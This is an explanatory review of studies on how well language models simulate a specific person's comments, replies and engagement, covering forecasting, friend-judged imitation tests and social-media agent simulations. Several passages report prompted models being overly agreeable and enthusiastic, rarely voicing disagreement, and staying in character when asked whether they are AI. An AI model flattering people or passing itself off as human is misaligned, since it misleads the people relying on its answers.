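### Learning about people from market prices

Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to train a simulator without individual people's comments. Their system, macro2mind, released in October 2026, learns from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections and interest-rate cuts. The price of a bet reflects what participants collectively think and moves when news changes their minds.

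The model is trained to forecast the next price from a market question, the recent prices and the day's news. Before answering, it names a few groups who might be trading, predicts how each will interpret the news, and considers how they will respond to one another. It is rewarded for a forecast that is close to the real price and in the right direction, and for following the required format. The researchers then give the trained model a real person's profile and an article, and ask for the comment that person would write.

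This raised Qwen3-4B's score on Humanual's political comments from 2.4 to 3.4 out of 100. The average for the six states rose from 7.7 to 9.5. These scores are not comparable with HumanLM's because a different model judged them under somewhat different rules.

Training a model to forecast market prices surprisingly improved its comment predictions, but the evidence that this works by teaching the model how people think is mixed. If it does, ordinary training on the same market data should help too, but that lowered the comment score to 1.5. The score improved only when the researchers also controlled which price movements the model practised on. They favoured movements that the model forecast much better after a hint about which groups had caused them, along with examples that were neither too easy nor too hard. The researchers take this as a sign that the model must learn from cases where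 understanding people matters. However, a one-point gain on a 100-point scale is small, and some of it could come from fewer failed outputs, since a reply that the scoring program couldn't read counted as zero.

A simpler method improved the score about half as much. It searched for the person's past interactions that shared words with the new post and added them to the prompt of the unmodified Qwen3-4B. This scored 2.9, while having the model first write a description of the person from their history scored 2.2, slightly below the ordinary profile. Retrieving past interactions did slightly better than macro2mind on two other tests, which involved predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer. This agrees with Schwager and colleagues' finding that comments are more useful than a description, and suggests that the author should pick out the regular's comments on related subjects.

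### Larger models

The simulators described so far are all small. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested larger ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, though newer models have since overtaken both. One part of the benchmark uses replies by 2,000 users of a Chinese microblogging site. The model is given about 15 of a person's past posts and must pick their real reply to a new post from four options. The other three are real replies that different users wrote to similar posts. Two further parts of the benchmark use Telegram messages and characters from novels.

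Averaged over the three parts, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 76.2% of the time, GPT-5 71.2% and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo 47.5%. Random guessing would score 25%. This is good evidence that stronger models are better at picking out a person's real reply, but the scores overstate how well the models could predict an arbitrary comment. Du and colleagues started with 8,045 microblog examples and, to avoid ambiguous questions, kept those where the real reply stood out most clearly from the alternatives. A model may also be able to reject some wrong options because they fit the new post badly, without considering the person.

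Writing a reply was much harder than choosing one. GPT-5 had the best results, but its accuracy was only 48.5% when a judge compared the replies it wrote with the options. Its replies averaged 2.13 on a 1-to-5 scale of similarity to the real reply. The judge was also GPT-5, so these scores may be somewhat generous. The scores for written replies are more relevant to an author with a draft, who has no list of options containing a regular commenter's future comment.

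An older study found a weakness in how a large model expressed disagreement. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate comments from 2016 in two Reddit communities, one supporting Donald Trump and the other Hillary Clinton. For each of 487 users, the model had all of that user's 2015 comments in the community and the 2016 discussion up to the comment it had to recreate.

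GPT-4 Turbo almost never wrote comments opposing the community's candidate, although 22.3% of the user histories in the Trump community and 11.0% in the Clinton community did oppose the candidate. Those percentages make the failure look somewhat worse than it was, because most of the real comments it had to predict were neutral. But even when the researchers gave the model an invented history that strongly attacked the candidate, fewer than 30% of its comments opposed the candidate. With an invented supportive history, over half of its comments were supportive.

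The invented history that attacks Trump refers to his time in office, which makes no sense in a discussion from 2016 and may have affected the results. Even so, the pattern fits the assistant's tendency to be agreeable. That tendency is a serious problem for an author, who probably wants a simulation mainly to find out who will object. GPT-4 Turbo is very old, and a 2026 model might disagree more readily. But an author should test this on old posts that the regular disliked before trusting a prediction that they will like a new one.

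### How much of a comment is predictable

No model could predict most comments word for word, because there are too many ways to say the same thing. Even if each word in a 20-word comment had only two equally likely options, any particular version would have about a one-in-a-million chance. It is more reasonable to hope that a model can predict a comment's topic, its main point and whether it will be favourable.

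*Context-Aware Sentiment Forecasting via LLM-based Multi-Perspective Role-Playing Agents* (Man, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict only how positive or negative a person's next comment would be. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral NeMo 12B wrote the comment from the person's history, posts by people they followed and the news. A separate program then rated its sentiment on a five-point scale. The rating matched that of the real comment 40–48% of the time for tweets about Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and 58–62% of the time for tweets about the 2020 US election. With only three options (negative, neutral or positive), the figures were 49–64% and 65–69%.

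These results are better than random, but the researchers compared their system with other forecasting methods, not with always guessing the most common rating. The ratings of the real comments also came from the program, which makes mistakes. The lower scores for the hurricane are still informative, because over 15% of those people were posting about what was happening to them in the storm, such as the state of their own homes, and a model can't learn that from their old tweets.

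Asking the model directly for a sentiment rating worked much worse than having it write a comment first. For the hurricane, accuracy dropped to between 17% and 29%. So the author might do better to ask the chatbot for the regular's comment, and then judge how favourable it is, than to ask whether she will like the post. Larger models may not have this problem.

How well people predict replies from the same history gives a rough idea of how much information it contains. On a subset of the TwinVoice questions, a majority vote of human judges picked the real reply from the options 66.0% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 60.0% of the time. This suggests that some of the models' errors occur because the histories contain too little information, not because of weaknesses in the models. Human accuracy isn't an upper limit, though, because a model could notice patterns that people miss, and people who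 know the writer might do better than strangers.

Most of these studies also lack a good lower limit. Two random readers' comments on the same post will already have a good deal in common, so a simulation of the regular should be closer to her comment than another reader's comment is. In a related comparison, Cirulli and colleagues averaged each person's real and simulated comments separately and checked whether the two averages were more similar than randomly matched ones. Prompts containing the person's real history did well, but so did prompts with no history. Much of the similarity therefore seems to have come from the discussion, which fits the small gain from personal history that Schwager and colleagues found after fine-tuning.

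### When the model has already seen the comment

Most of these comments were public for months or years before researchers used them, so a model may have been trained on the comment it has to predict. The usual precautions don't prevent this. Schwager and colleagues made sure that nobody appeared in both their fine-tuning data and their test, and Wu and colleagues tested mainly on posts newer than those used to train HumanLM. Both steps keep the answers out of the researchers' own training data, but neither controls what the original model had already learned.

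The risk that a model has already seen the test data differs between datasets. Schwager and colleagues' English tweets date from August 2023 or earlier, before Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024. Humanual's business emails come from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and have been a standard public dataset for many years. Its Reddit, Medium and YouTube comments run into the autumn of 2025, after the release of Qwen3. The test uses the newest posts, so many of those comments are probably too recent for the model to have seen.

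If the results came from memorised comments, HumanLM should do especially well on the old emails. It scored 6.7 on them, compared with 12.6 on the political comments and 25.6 on the Reddit dilemmas. Emails may be harder for other reasons, but leakage would not produce this pattern. The very low word overlap in Schwager and colleagues' results also suggests that their small models were not reproducing real replies.

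Results from larger models need more caution because these models remember more of their training data. Du and colleagues found that average performance was highest on characters from novels in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Language models have very probably trained on those books, so a model could recognise the scene and recall what the character says next. The wrong options may also have been easier to spot because a language model wrote them. In the 2016 Reddit study, the prompt included the person's username. GPT-4 Turbo could in principle have linked it to that person's other comments, including the missing one, although its failure to disagree suggests that this didn't help it much.

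A high score on old public comments would be hard to trust for a current frontier model, because the model may remember the comments it is asked to predict. Such models can name many Reddit commenters, so they have clearly retained a great deal about prolific users. Remembering a regular commenter's other comments is legitimate and helps an author predict that person's reaction to a draft. Remembering the answer is a problem only in tests, since nobody has commented on an unpublished draft.

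The author could avoid most of these difficulties with a small test on comments the regular posted after the model's training data ended. For each comment, the author would give the chatbot only what the regular had written before it and ask for a prediction. The author could then repeat the test with a different reader's past comments in the prompt. If those predictions were just as close to what the regular wrote, the chatbot would be predicting a typical reader of the blog rather than her in particular.

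## Whether acquaintances can tell the simulation from the person

Automatic scores can't show whether a simulated comment would seem right to somebody who knows the regular. A friend of hers might notice at once that the comment has exclamation marks, which she never uses, or that it accepts a claim she would have challenged. In three recent projects, researchers built simulations from people's private messages and asked friends and acquaintances to judge them. The simulations fooled these judges fairly often, but that is weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it sounds. All three projects also used small or old models, so they don't show what a current frontier model could do.

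### Three minutes with a friend

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) simulated 12 people from message histories going back as far as 11 years. The 114 judges all knew the person they were judging, and ranged from casual acquaintances to close family. In each round, a judge chatted by text for three minutes with either the real person or a simulation, starting from a set topic such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza or the person's favourite holiday. The judge then rated the chat partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human) and was told which it was before the next chat.

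For some of the simulations, the researchers prompted commercial models from 2024 with 15 to 38 of the person's messages. For others, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the person's conversations. Most versions also had a memory system that summarised the person's message history and looked up relevant parts during the chat.

The best version was the Llama model with the full training data and the memory system. Participants took it for the real person in 44.4% of 108 chats, while they took the real people for human in only 70.5% of chats. That second rate is a more natural comparison than 50%, because participants met one partner at a time and could have called every one of them an AI.

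If *H* is the share of real people whom judges label human and *S* is the share of simulations, a judge who meets equal numbers of both will be right

(*H* + 1 − *S*) / 2

of the time. A perfect simulation would bring this down to 50%. The last column of the table gives the result for each version.

| Partner | Chats | Labelled human | Judge's accuracy with an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93 | 5.4% | 83% |
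| o1, prompted | 90 | 12.5% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 96 | 25.0% | 73% |
| Llama, 500 training examples | 94 | 25.4% | 73% |
| Llama, 4,000 training examples | 111 | 35.1% | 68% |
| Llama, full training data, no memory | 93 | 42.1% | 64% |
| Llama, full training data and memory | 108 | 44.4% | 63% |
| The real person | 285 | 70.5% | |

Acquaintances could tell the best simulation from the person, but not reliably. They also called the real person an AI in almost three out of ten chats with that person. About 72% of all the chats were with simulations, and participants may have grown suspicious of everybody as they kept learning this after each round.

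An author who uses a chatbot is prompting a model, and the prompted models did much worse. Shi and colleagues found that these models' responses were recognizable because they were too enthusiastic, even when the personal details were right. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found a similar weakness in a much larger sample of over 400 writers. The models it tested could approximate a person's style in news and email, but struggled with the informal writing of blogs and forums.

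Fine-tuning on 500 examples only matched the best prompted model, so a model fine-tuned on the regular's two hundred comments probably wouldn't fool her friends.

### Friends and strangers

A simulation can seem very plausible to people who have never met the person it imitates. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages, about 73,000 in total. The volunteer answered 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Five simulations, all built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, answered the same questions. Judges then ranked the six answers to each question by how likely each seemed to be the volunteer's.

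Seven of the judges had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years, and none of them was a close relative. They ranked the real answer first more often than any simulated one. The real answer also did significantly better than the best simulation in direct comparisons.

The other five judges were strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographics. The real answers were not their most common first choice. They significantly preferred the answers of a model that could look up the volunteer's old messages but had not been fine-tuned on them. Friends ranked that type of simulation among the worst. The strangers may have liked its clear, complete chatbot answers because they couldn't have known that the volunteer doesn't write like that.

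An older experiment found the same gap between experts and laypeople. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the works of Daniel Dennett. Judges had to pick Dennett's real answer to a philosophical question from five options, so guessing would score 20%. Experts on his work scored 51%, readers of a philosophy blog 48%, and ordinary participants close to chance. For some questions, the experts preferred one of the model's answers to Dennett's own.

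In Shi and colleagues' study, participants who texted the person more often were better at spotting the simulation, but the closeness of their relationship did not predict how well they did. Even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted the person. This suggests that a blog's author who has read two hundred of a regular's comments could judge a simulated one better than her brother could, even if the author has never met her.

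### Style from training, opinions from memory

Guo and colleagues compared fine-tuning on the volunteer's messages with *retrieval*, which searches the archive for messages related to the question and puts the closest ones in the prompt. They tried fine-tuning on its own, as well as two retrieval systems with and without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where the volunteer's brevity and informal phrasing matter, while retrieval helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. When asked about films and television, the model with only fine-tuning wrote "I'm into mysteries and sci-fi. What about you?", which was about the right length but vague. The model with only retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. The model with both wrote "Mostly sci-fi, like Interstellar. How about you?"

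A question about big and small cities shows the weakness of fine-tuning more clearly. The volunteer answered "Big cities" and gave a reason. The reply from the model with only fine-tuning was that both had their appeal, followed by the same question in return. The replies from all four versions with retrieval leaned towards big cities. A noncommittal reply is of little use to an author who wants to know whether the regular will object, even if it sounds like her.

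A plausible explanation for the split is that every message in the training data gives the model some practice at the volunteer's style, but the volunteer may have mentioned a view on cities only twice in ten years. Those two messages may have little effect during fine-tuning, whereas a search can find them and include them in the model's prompt.

Friends preferred fine-tuning plus retrieval overall, choosing it over retrieval alone 69% of the time and over fine-tuning alone 61% of the time. They also chose fine-tuning alone over retrieval alone 61% of the time. The evidence that their preferences varied by type of question is weaker, because Guo and colleagues base it on which answers the friends ranked first for each type, without a separate significance test.

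Shi and colleagues found something similar with their memory system. Adding it to the fully trained Llama model raised the average rating from 3.50 to 4.17 on personal topics and lowered it from 3.48 to 3.19 on general ones. Those differences are small compared with their margins of error, but the researchers also noticed that the model sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong, which is consistent with the drop.

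Guo and colleagues gave their strongest system the most recent year of a volunteer's messages, then the last two years, and so on up to ten. Its answers improved steadily until about eight years, then levelled off and got slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the oldest messages reflect habits the volunteer has since dropped. However, they measured this with word-overlap scores rather than human judges, and each extra year made the history both longer and older, so the test can't separate the two effects. The result doesn't establish eight years as a rule, but there is little reason for an author to throw away the regular's comments from three years ago.

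It probably matters more that the messages come from the right setting. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, describe early versions of a system that imitated one of them. It was polite and reserved when it had only his family WhatsApp messages, and flirted aggressively when it had only his Tinder messages. The author with the draft is lucky here, because the regular wrote all of her comments for the same blog.

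### Friends as impersonators

Wellyanto and colleagues designed the *Personal Imitation Game* to measure how well people can imitate someone they know, as a baseline for judging other imitations. An interrogator chats with two hidden players for up to ten minutes. One is the target, who behaves naturally, and the other pretends to be the target. All three know one another. They discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal questions that would immediately reveal the target. The interrogator then has to say which player is the target.

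The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three people, without any AI. Interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Friends were surprisingly bad at telling a friend from another friend imitating them, partly because few people have a characteristic position on topics like stranded elephants.

The AI version imitated the study's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning and searched an archive of 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, about 39% of them sent by him. The prompt also contained his personality scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The judges were 20 friends who had known him for 2 to 13 years. They did not know that an AI was taking part.

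In the first set of games, the AI took the author's place and one of his friends tried to impersonate him. Interrogators picked the AI as the real author in 7 of 10 rounds. In later games the author played against the AI, and interrogators correctly chose him in 13 of 20.

The researchers acknowledge that neither result differs significantly from chance. To reach the usual 5% threshold, interrogators would have had to make the same choice in at least 9 of the 10 rounds or 15 of the 20. The researchers present the ordering only as a hypothesis.

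The all-human games also cast doubt on the claim that the system imitates people better than their friends do. Impersonators in those games beat the real target in 13 of 30 rounds (43%), while the AI beat the real author in 7 of 20 (35%). The two sets of games involved different people, so this doesn't show that humans are better, but it is a reason not to rely on the 7 out of 10. The interrogators in those ten rounds also knew the friend doing the impression, and may sometimes have rejected him because they recognised his habits, not because the AI was so convincing.

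Other features of the design could have skewed the results in either direction. By the time the author played against the AI, all the participants had seen its messages, and half had spent a round impersonating him. He was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him less convincing.

### What gave the system away

Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed the players after each session and sorted the clues they mentioned into 12 types. Most of the all-human groups relied on only four: word choice, small writing habits (such as typos, spellings and emojis), conscientiousness and extraversion. Players rarely mentioned the target's values and preferences, which the author with the draft most wants to know about.

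The AI reproduced the author's writing habits but overused or misplaced them. One friend complained about "the overuse of emojis", and another noticed that it opened three messages the same way, with "Yo bruh". A third pointed out that the author does write "let's gooooo", but usually at the end of a conversation, and the AI used it far too early.

Exaggeration is easy to produce by accident. Suppose the author uses a catchphrase in one message out of fifty. The AI sent about 14 messages per game in the first set of rounds, so a faithful imitation would use the phrase at least once in only

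1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 25%

of games. A model whose prompt lists the phrase as typical of him may well use it every time. An author should be wary for the same reason of a simulated comment that fits in all of the regular's favourite expressions.

Friends also noticed that the AI was too agreeable. One called it incompetent, got no reaction, and said the real author "would've pushed back". Others complained of repetition, vague answers, and messages that replied to everything at once like a closing summary. This agreeableness resembles GPT-4 Turbo's reluctance to disagree on Reddit, but here the prompt may be partly responsible, since it told the model to stay on topic.

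The AI made little use of what it could have known about the author's life. When the real author mentioned New Orleans, one friend recognised him because they had been there together for a bachelor party. The AI saw the same message but did not follow up on the mention of New Orleans.

Shi and colleagues' participants found that they could detect a simulation more dependably by asking about current events or where the person was at that moment, which the models couldn't know. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the models stayed in character. The first method doesn't help an author much, since a comment on a blog post gives no chance to ask follow-up questions.

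A much smaller study suggests that judges depend heavily on style. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), 15 postgraduates compared a real reply from a Twitter conversation with a model's reply and said which sounded more like the person. Seven chose the real reply, five chose the model's, and three said both. When the model worked from a paraphrase of the conversation that removed the person's informal style, 14 chose the real reply and nobody chose the model's. The study doesn't report that the judges knew the person, and from the totals, each judge apparently saw only one example of each kind.

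### Passing for someone and predicting them

A simulated reply can pass as a regular commenter's even when she would have written something very different. For example, if she is likely to attack the draft but the simulation produces a warm comment in her usual style, the post's author may find it entirely believable.

The best evidence on this question comes from a study of public figures, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 520 answers that panellists had given on the BBC's political debate programme *Question Time* and had GPT-4 Turbo impersonate each panellist in answering the same questions, given only the first paragraph of that person's Wikipedia article. A representative sample of 948 British adults, who believed that all the answers were real, rated the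 imitations as more authentic than the panellists' real answers.

Participants rated a real answer as less authentic when the researchers attributed it to the wrong panellist, so they weren't just approving anything fluent. Ratings from participants who knew the speaker well followed almost the same pattern as everybody else's, although with fewer of them the differences were no longer statistically significant.

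Yet participants judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answer, and only about a third to be similar. How authentic an imitation seemed was almost unrelated to how closely it matched the real answer. The researchers read 50 of the mismatched pairs and found that 13 took different positions. At that rate, about 13% of all the imitations would take a different position from the real answer. In another 14 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo answered a question that the real panellist had dodged, which matters because evasion is a fairly important part of how politicians answer.

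These panellists were speaking live, and some participants said that a prepared answer would naturally be more coherent. Blog comments are closer to the model's usual kind of writing, so the imitations might have a smaller advantage there. But a judge who sees only a simulated comment can still assess only whether it is plausible, not whether it is right.

People who judge simulations of themselves, as in HumanLM's live study, can compare the simulated opinion with their own, but even they find it hard to judge opinion separately from style. In pilot tests for *AI and My Values* (2026), participants naturally judged both at once when asked whether an answer sounded like them.

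A high pass rate can also reflect weak judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether Finns could tell a model from a human in Finnish, and judges were right in 17 of 36 games and wrong in 16. The paper notes that such a score alone can't distinguish skilful mimicry from poor judging. Interrogators also did little better than chance in the all-human Personal Imitation Games, where AI mimicry can't explain the result.

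The studies also imitated very few people, 12 in Shi and colleagues' study and one in each of the other two. More judges wouldn't fix this. Someone who uses a lot of emojis and slang may be much easier to imitate than someone who writes plainly, or much easier to overdo, and two volunteers are too few to tell which. Most of Shi and colleagues' participants were computer science students in their early twenties, and all 20 judges of the AI in the Personal Imitation Game were men.

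Of the three designs, Guo and colleagues' comes closest to testing prediction, because the volunteer and the simulations answered the same questions independently. However, the judges ranked the answers by plausibility rather than marking whether each simulated answer expressed the same opinion as the real one. The only direct comparison with the real answers measured word overlap, and the best system scored 0.198 out of 1 for single words.

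## Predicting whether someone will respond, and deciding whether to reply

Most people who read a post never answer it, and even the regular commenter responds to only one post in five, so whether she would comment at all needs a separate prediction. Friends who judge a simulated message and researchers who score a simulated comment leave this question out, because they assume the person had something to say.

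### One reader in a hundred

Suppose 10,000 people read a post and 100 reply. A predictor correctly identifies 80% of the repliers but wrongly flags 10% of the other readers as repliers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who reply | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Readers who stay silent | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged readers reply, so the predictor is right about only 7% of the people it flags. Rare matches caused the same problem for the account-matching system. If a share π of readers reply, and the predictor flags a share *t* of them and a share *f* of the others, its precision is

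πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half of its flags to be right in this example, the predictor could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of the silent readers.

Overall accuracy is misleading here. The predictor is right about 8,990 of the 10,000 readers, or 90%, but predicting silence for every reader would be right 99% of the time.

Tests on *balanced* data, which contain equal numbers of each outcome, hide it too. If half the people in a test were repliers, 89% of the same predictor's flags would be right. A model trained on such data will also give probabilities that are far too high for real readers. Multiplying the odds by π/(1 − π) corrects this. If π is 1% and the model gives a 90% chance of a reply, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:11, which is a probability of about 8%.

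The author's question about the regular is easier to answer because she comments so often. With π at one in five, two thirds of the same predictor's flags would be right. Predicting which of the thousands of occasional readers will comment is much harder.

### Tests in which everybody responds

*Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?* (Qiu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict the kind of response a person would make to a popular tweet. It used 3,990 cases from the debate about COVID-19 vaccines in autumn 2020. These were split equally between retweets, quotes (retweets with a comment added) and "rewrites" (new tweets on the same subject), so guessing would score 33.3%.

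| Information given to the model | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tweet | 33.8% | 33.2% | 35.4% |
| The tweet and the user's profile | 42.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| The tweet, the profile and past reactions | 28.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |

The best of these results, 53.2%, was below the 57.1% that the researchers got by fine-tuning BERT, a much smaller and older language model. But only BERT was trained on labelled examples of what users did, so the gap probably has more to do with those examples than with which model understands people better.

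The three newer models predicted "quote" far too often, especially when they had only the tweet. That may be another case of chatbots tending to write something. Profiles and past reactions made their predictions more balanced, but past reactions also made them less accurate. Past reactions did help with the content of the response, raising the share of DeepSeek-R1's texts that matched the real stance from 63% to 70%, even as its accuracy about the type of response fell by nearly 20 points.

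Users in the data had between 1 and 31 past reactions. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did worst with a single example and improved as the number grew, so the drop might not occur for an author with two hundred comments. All three models are also old, and a current one might do better with a few examples.

The test has no "ignore" option. Everyone in it had retweeted, quoted or rewritten a tweet, so a model could score 100% without being able to predict who would scroll past. Some of the people who posted rewrites may never have seen the popular tweet, because the researchers found rewrites by searching the following week's tweets for similar text.

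A larger dataset from the social network Bluesky has the same gap. In *Predicting Social Media User Actions*, White and Shimorina (2025) used 6.4 million conversations, each ending in one of 12 actions. They point out that doing nothing isn't among the 12, although it may be the most common choice on the platform. Even with inaction left out, replies made up only 0.74% of the actions, compared with 68% for follows and 29% for likes.

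Their system won a 2025 competition on this data, using a large language model only to write the text of replies. To predict actions, it first looked up how other people had reacted to the same post. If at least ten had reacted and nearly all had done the same thing, it predicted that action. Otherwise it used conventional machine learning. The lookup worked because many posts drew an almost unanimous reaction from similar users, which suggests that the post often matters more than the individual. The lookup can't help with an unpublished draft, because nobody has reacted to it yet. The system also predicted behaviour for 25 clusters of similar users, not for particular people.

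Researchers leave out people who don't reply largely because public archives don't show who read a post without responding. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulates a technology forum where agents can do nothing on any turn. But the real forum's records don't show how many people read without posting, so the researchers had to set the weights for reading and searching by rule of thumb.

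### Tests that allow for a "no"

*SoMe* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes 3,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular user would like, repost or comment on a post. The models could use software tools to look up the user's profile and earlier posts. Qwen3-32B did best, with 67.0%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (57.5%) and GPT-4o (55.2%). Random guessing would score 50%. Some small models scored below that, in part because they failed to finish the task. Llama-3.1-8B completed only about two thirds of the questions and scored 34.2%.

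Even the best model's 67% probably overstates how well it predicts responses. The posts labeled "no" were chosen at random, and the user may never have seen them. A model can often reject a random post by its subject, since someone who writes about football all day is unlikely to comment on a skincare tip. The author needs to predict when the regular will read a post on a subject she cares about, from a blog she likes, and still not reply.

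Platforms' own logs are better evidence because they can record what a user saw as well as what the user did. *Vela* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, uses logs of what 100,000 people on a social media platform viewed, searched for, bought, posted, followed and hid. Models receive one stretch of a person's log and answer questions about what comes next, such as which products the person will buy. Models also summarize the person's interests or explain something the person did.

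Fine-tuning on these logs raised Qwen3.6-35B's score on new users from 51.5 to 63.0 out of 100. Kimi K3, which is about 80 times its size, scored 64.0. Some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that the grader scores highly, because the same large model (Qwen3.8) wrote the training answers and graded many of the test answers. Fine-tuning added only 0.2 points on a separate test of predicting which items people would buy, which was scored by a fixed rule.

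Vela's logs could in principle show when somebody saw a post and did nothing, but its questions don't use them that way. Only 7 of the 91 question types concern posting, and the 2 about negative reactions concern posts that the user hid, which is still a reaction.

The author may actually have better data on the regular's silence than most researchers have on anybody's. The blog's archive lists every post, so it shows which ones she left without a comment. It doesn't show whether she read them, and the chance of a comment depends on both:

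P(she comments) = P(she reads the post) × P(she comments | she reads it)

But the author can predict whether she will comment without separating the two. For a few dozen recent posts, the author could ask a chatbot for the probability that she commented, giving it only what she had written earlier, and average the squared errors. Always answering 20% would give an average error of

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

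The chatbot's answers would have to do better than that to be worth more than counting her past comments.

### What X predicts about its users

X has published some of the code that decides which posts appear in a user's "For You" feed. For each user and post, the system estimates the probability of several actions and adds them up:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability that this user takes it)

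In the version released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). A 1% chance of a reply therefore added 0.135 to a post's score, while a 10% chance of a like added 0.05. A post could rank highly for someone who was almost certain not to reply. X cut the weight of a reply to 5.0 in the figures it published in August 2026.

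The company had released a new version of the system that January. X (2026) describes the ranking model as a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from its sister company's language model Grok-1. It predicts actions instead of words, including how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or click on a post. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the model works from the user's history and no longer relies on hand-designed features.

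Predicting whether someone will respond is much closer to what the author needs than a chatbot's invented comment, because the answer can be "probably not". The prediction is also about a particular person, but it can rest entirely on patterns in her behaviour. A system might learn that she replies to short posts by four accounts, mostly in the evening, without estimating what she believes about any of them.

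The code shows what X tries to predict, but not how often the predictions are right. The details may also go out of date quickly. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours.

### Agents that can scroll past

Researchers can also set up a model as an *agent*, which receives a feed of posts and decides what to do as a simulated user. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) used the small model Qwen3.5-4B and found that how often agents engage depends heavily on their instructions.

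The researchers showed each agent ten posts at a time and allowed it up to 12 actions, such as posting, replying and liking. The agents used nearly all of them. When the researchers raised the limit to 20, agents averaged 15.6 actions with a chronological feed and 16.9 with a feed chosen by a recommendation system. The researchers considered this implausibly high for ten posts and added instructions to behave more realistically. The strongest version, which also had agents reason before acting, cut the number of actions to about two.

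Activity fell by a factor of about eight, even though the characters and posts were the same. The instructions also shifted activity from writing posts towards likes and replies, and shrank or removed the difference between the two feeds. If a simulated audience seems unusually talkative or quiet, a sentence in the prompt may well be the cause. An author who asks whether the regular would comment should expect the same sensitivity to wording.

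*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically what makes agents engage. The researchers, a different team from the one behind the Funhouse Mirrors studies, built 558 agents on Qwen-8B with profiles from real users of the Chinese network Weibo. The agents could read, like, repost or quote posts about the AI company DeepSeek. The researchers varied the length of the feed and the prompt's description of other people's habits. They also showed agents how many likes and reposts each post had received from other agents.

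Reading without doing anything else made up 73% to 98% of actions, depending on the conditions. Longer feeds made agents more selective. The researchers' statistical model implies that the chance of engaging fell from about 6% with 7 posts in the feed to under 2% with 33, when agents had no information about habits and the measure of popularity was zero. Agents engaged much more with popular posts.

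Telling agents what other users typically did greatly changed how they engaged. Without such information, reposts made up less than 2% of likes, reposts and quotes combined. When the prompt described reposting as typical, they made up between 62% and 83%. That prompt also made agents less likely to engage with unpopular posts, although it contained no information about how often people engage. With very popular posts, agents with long feeds engaged more than those with the shortest, the reverse of the usual effect of feed length.

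Much of this fits theories of how people behave when they have too much to read or can see what others like. But Peng, Tian and colleagues compared agents under different conditions and did not compare each agent with the Weibo user behind its profile, so the agents could have the right general tendencies and still ignore the wrong posts.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) gives its agents, which run on the small model Mistral 7B, only general cues. Each agent sees a post and how many of the accounts it follows support it, then answers yes or no when asked whether to reshare the post. Every agent has the same description, a user who "tries to maximize engagement", and none is told who wrote the post or which accounts support it. This is a reasonable simplification for studying how posts spread, but it removes everything that would make one person's decision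 different from another's.

### Comments on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where all the participants are AI agents, so it shows what agents do outside an experiment. In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) analysed about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from three weeks in January and February 2026 to find out whether agents were responding to the posts they commented on.

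For a sample of about 50,000 comments, the researchers compared how many words each comment shared with its own post and, on average, with ten random posts, ignoring common words such as "the". They found that 65% of comments shared no more words with their own post than with the random ones. Many were short, generic remarks such as "This is what unity looks like!" A comment can discuss a post in different words, so the researchers also used embeddings to compare meanings. Of the comments that shared no words with their post, only 29% were meaningfully related to it.

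These figures would be easier to interpret next to the same figures for a human site. The real reply of "LOL" to NASA's temperature announcement would fail the word test too. Shekkizhar and Earle also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify 2,000 comments, and it labeled 28% as spam and 22% as off-topic. They picked fixed numbers of comments with high, zero and negative scores on the word test, so those percentages don't describe Moltbook as a whole.

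Only 5% of comments answered another comment instead of the original post. These replies were much more specific, and only 27% shared no words with the comment they answered, compared with 56% for comments on posts. The researchers suggest that models trained to take turns in a conversation do better when they have one particular message to answer.

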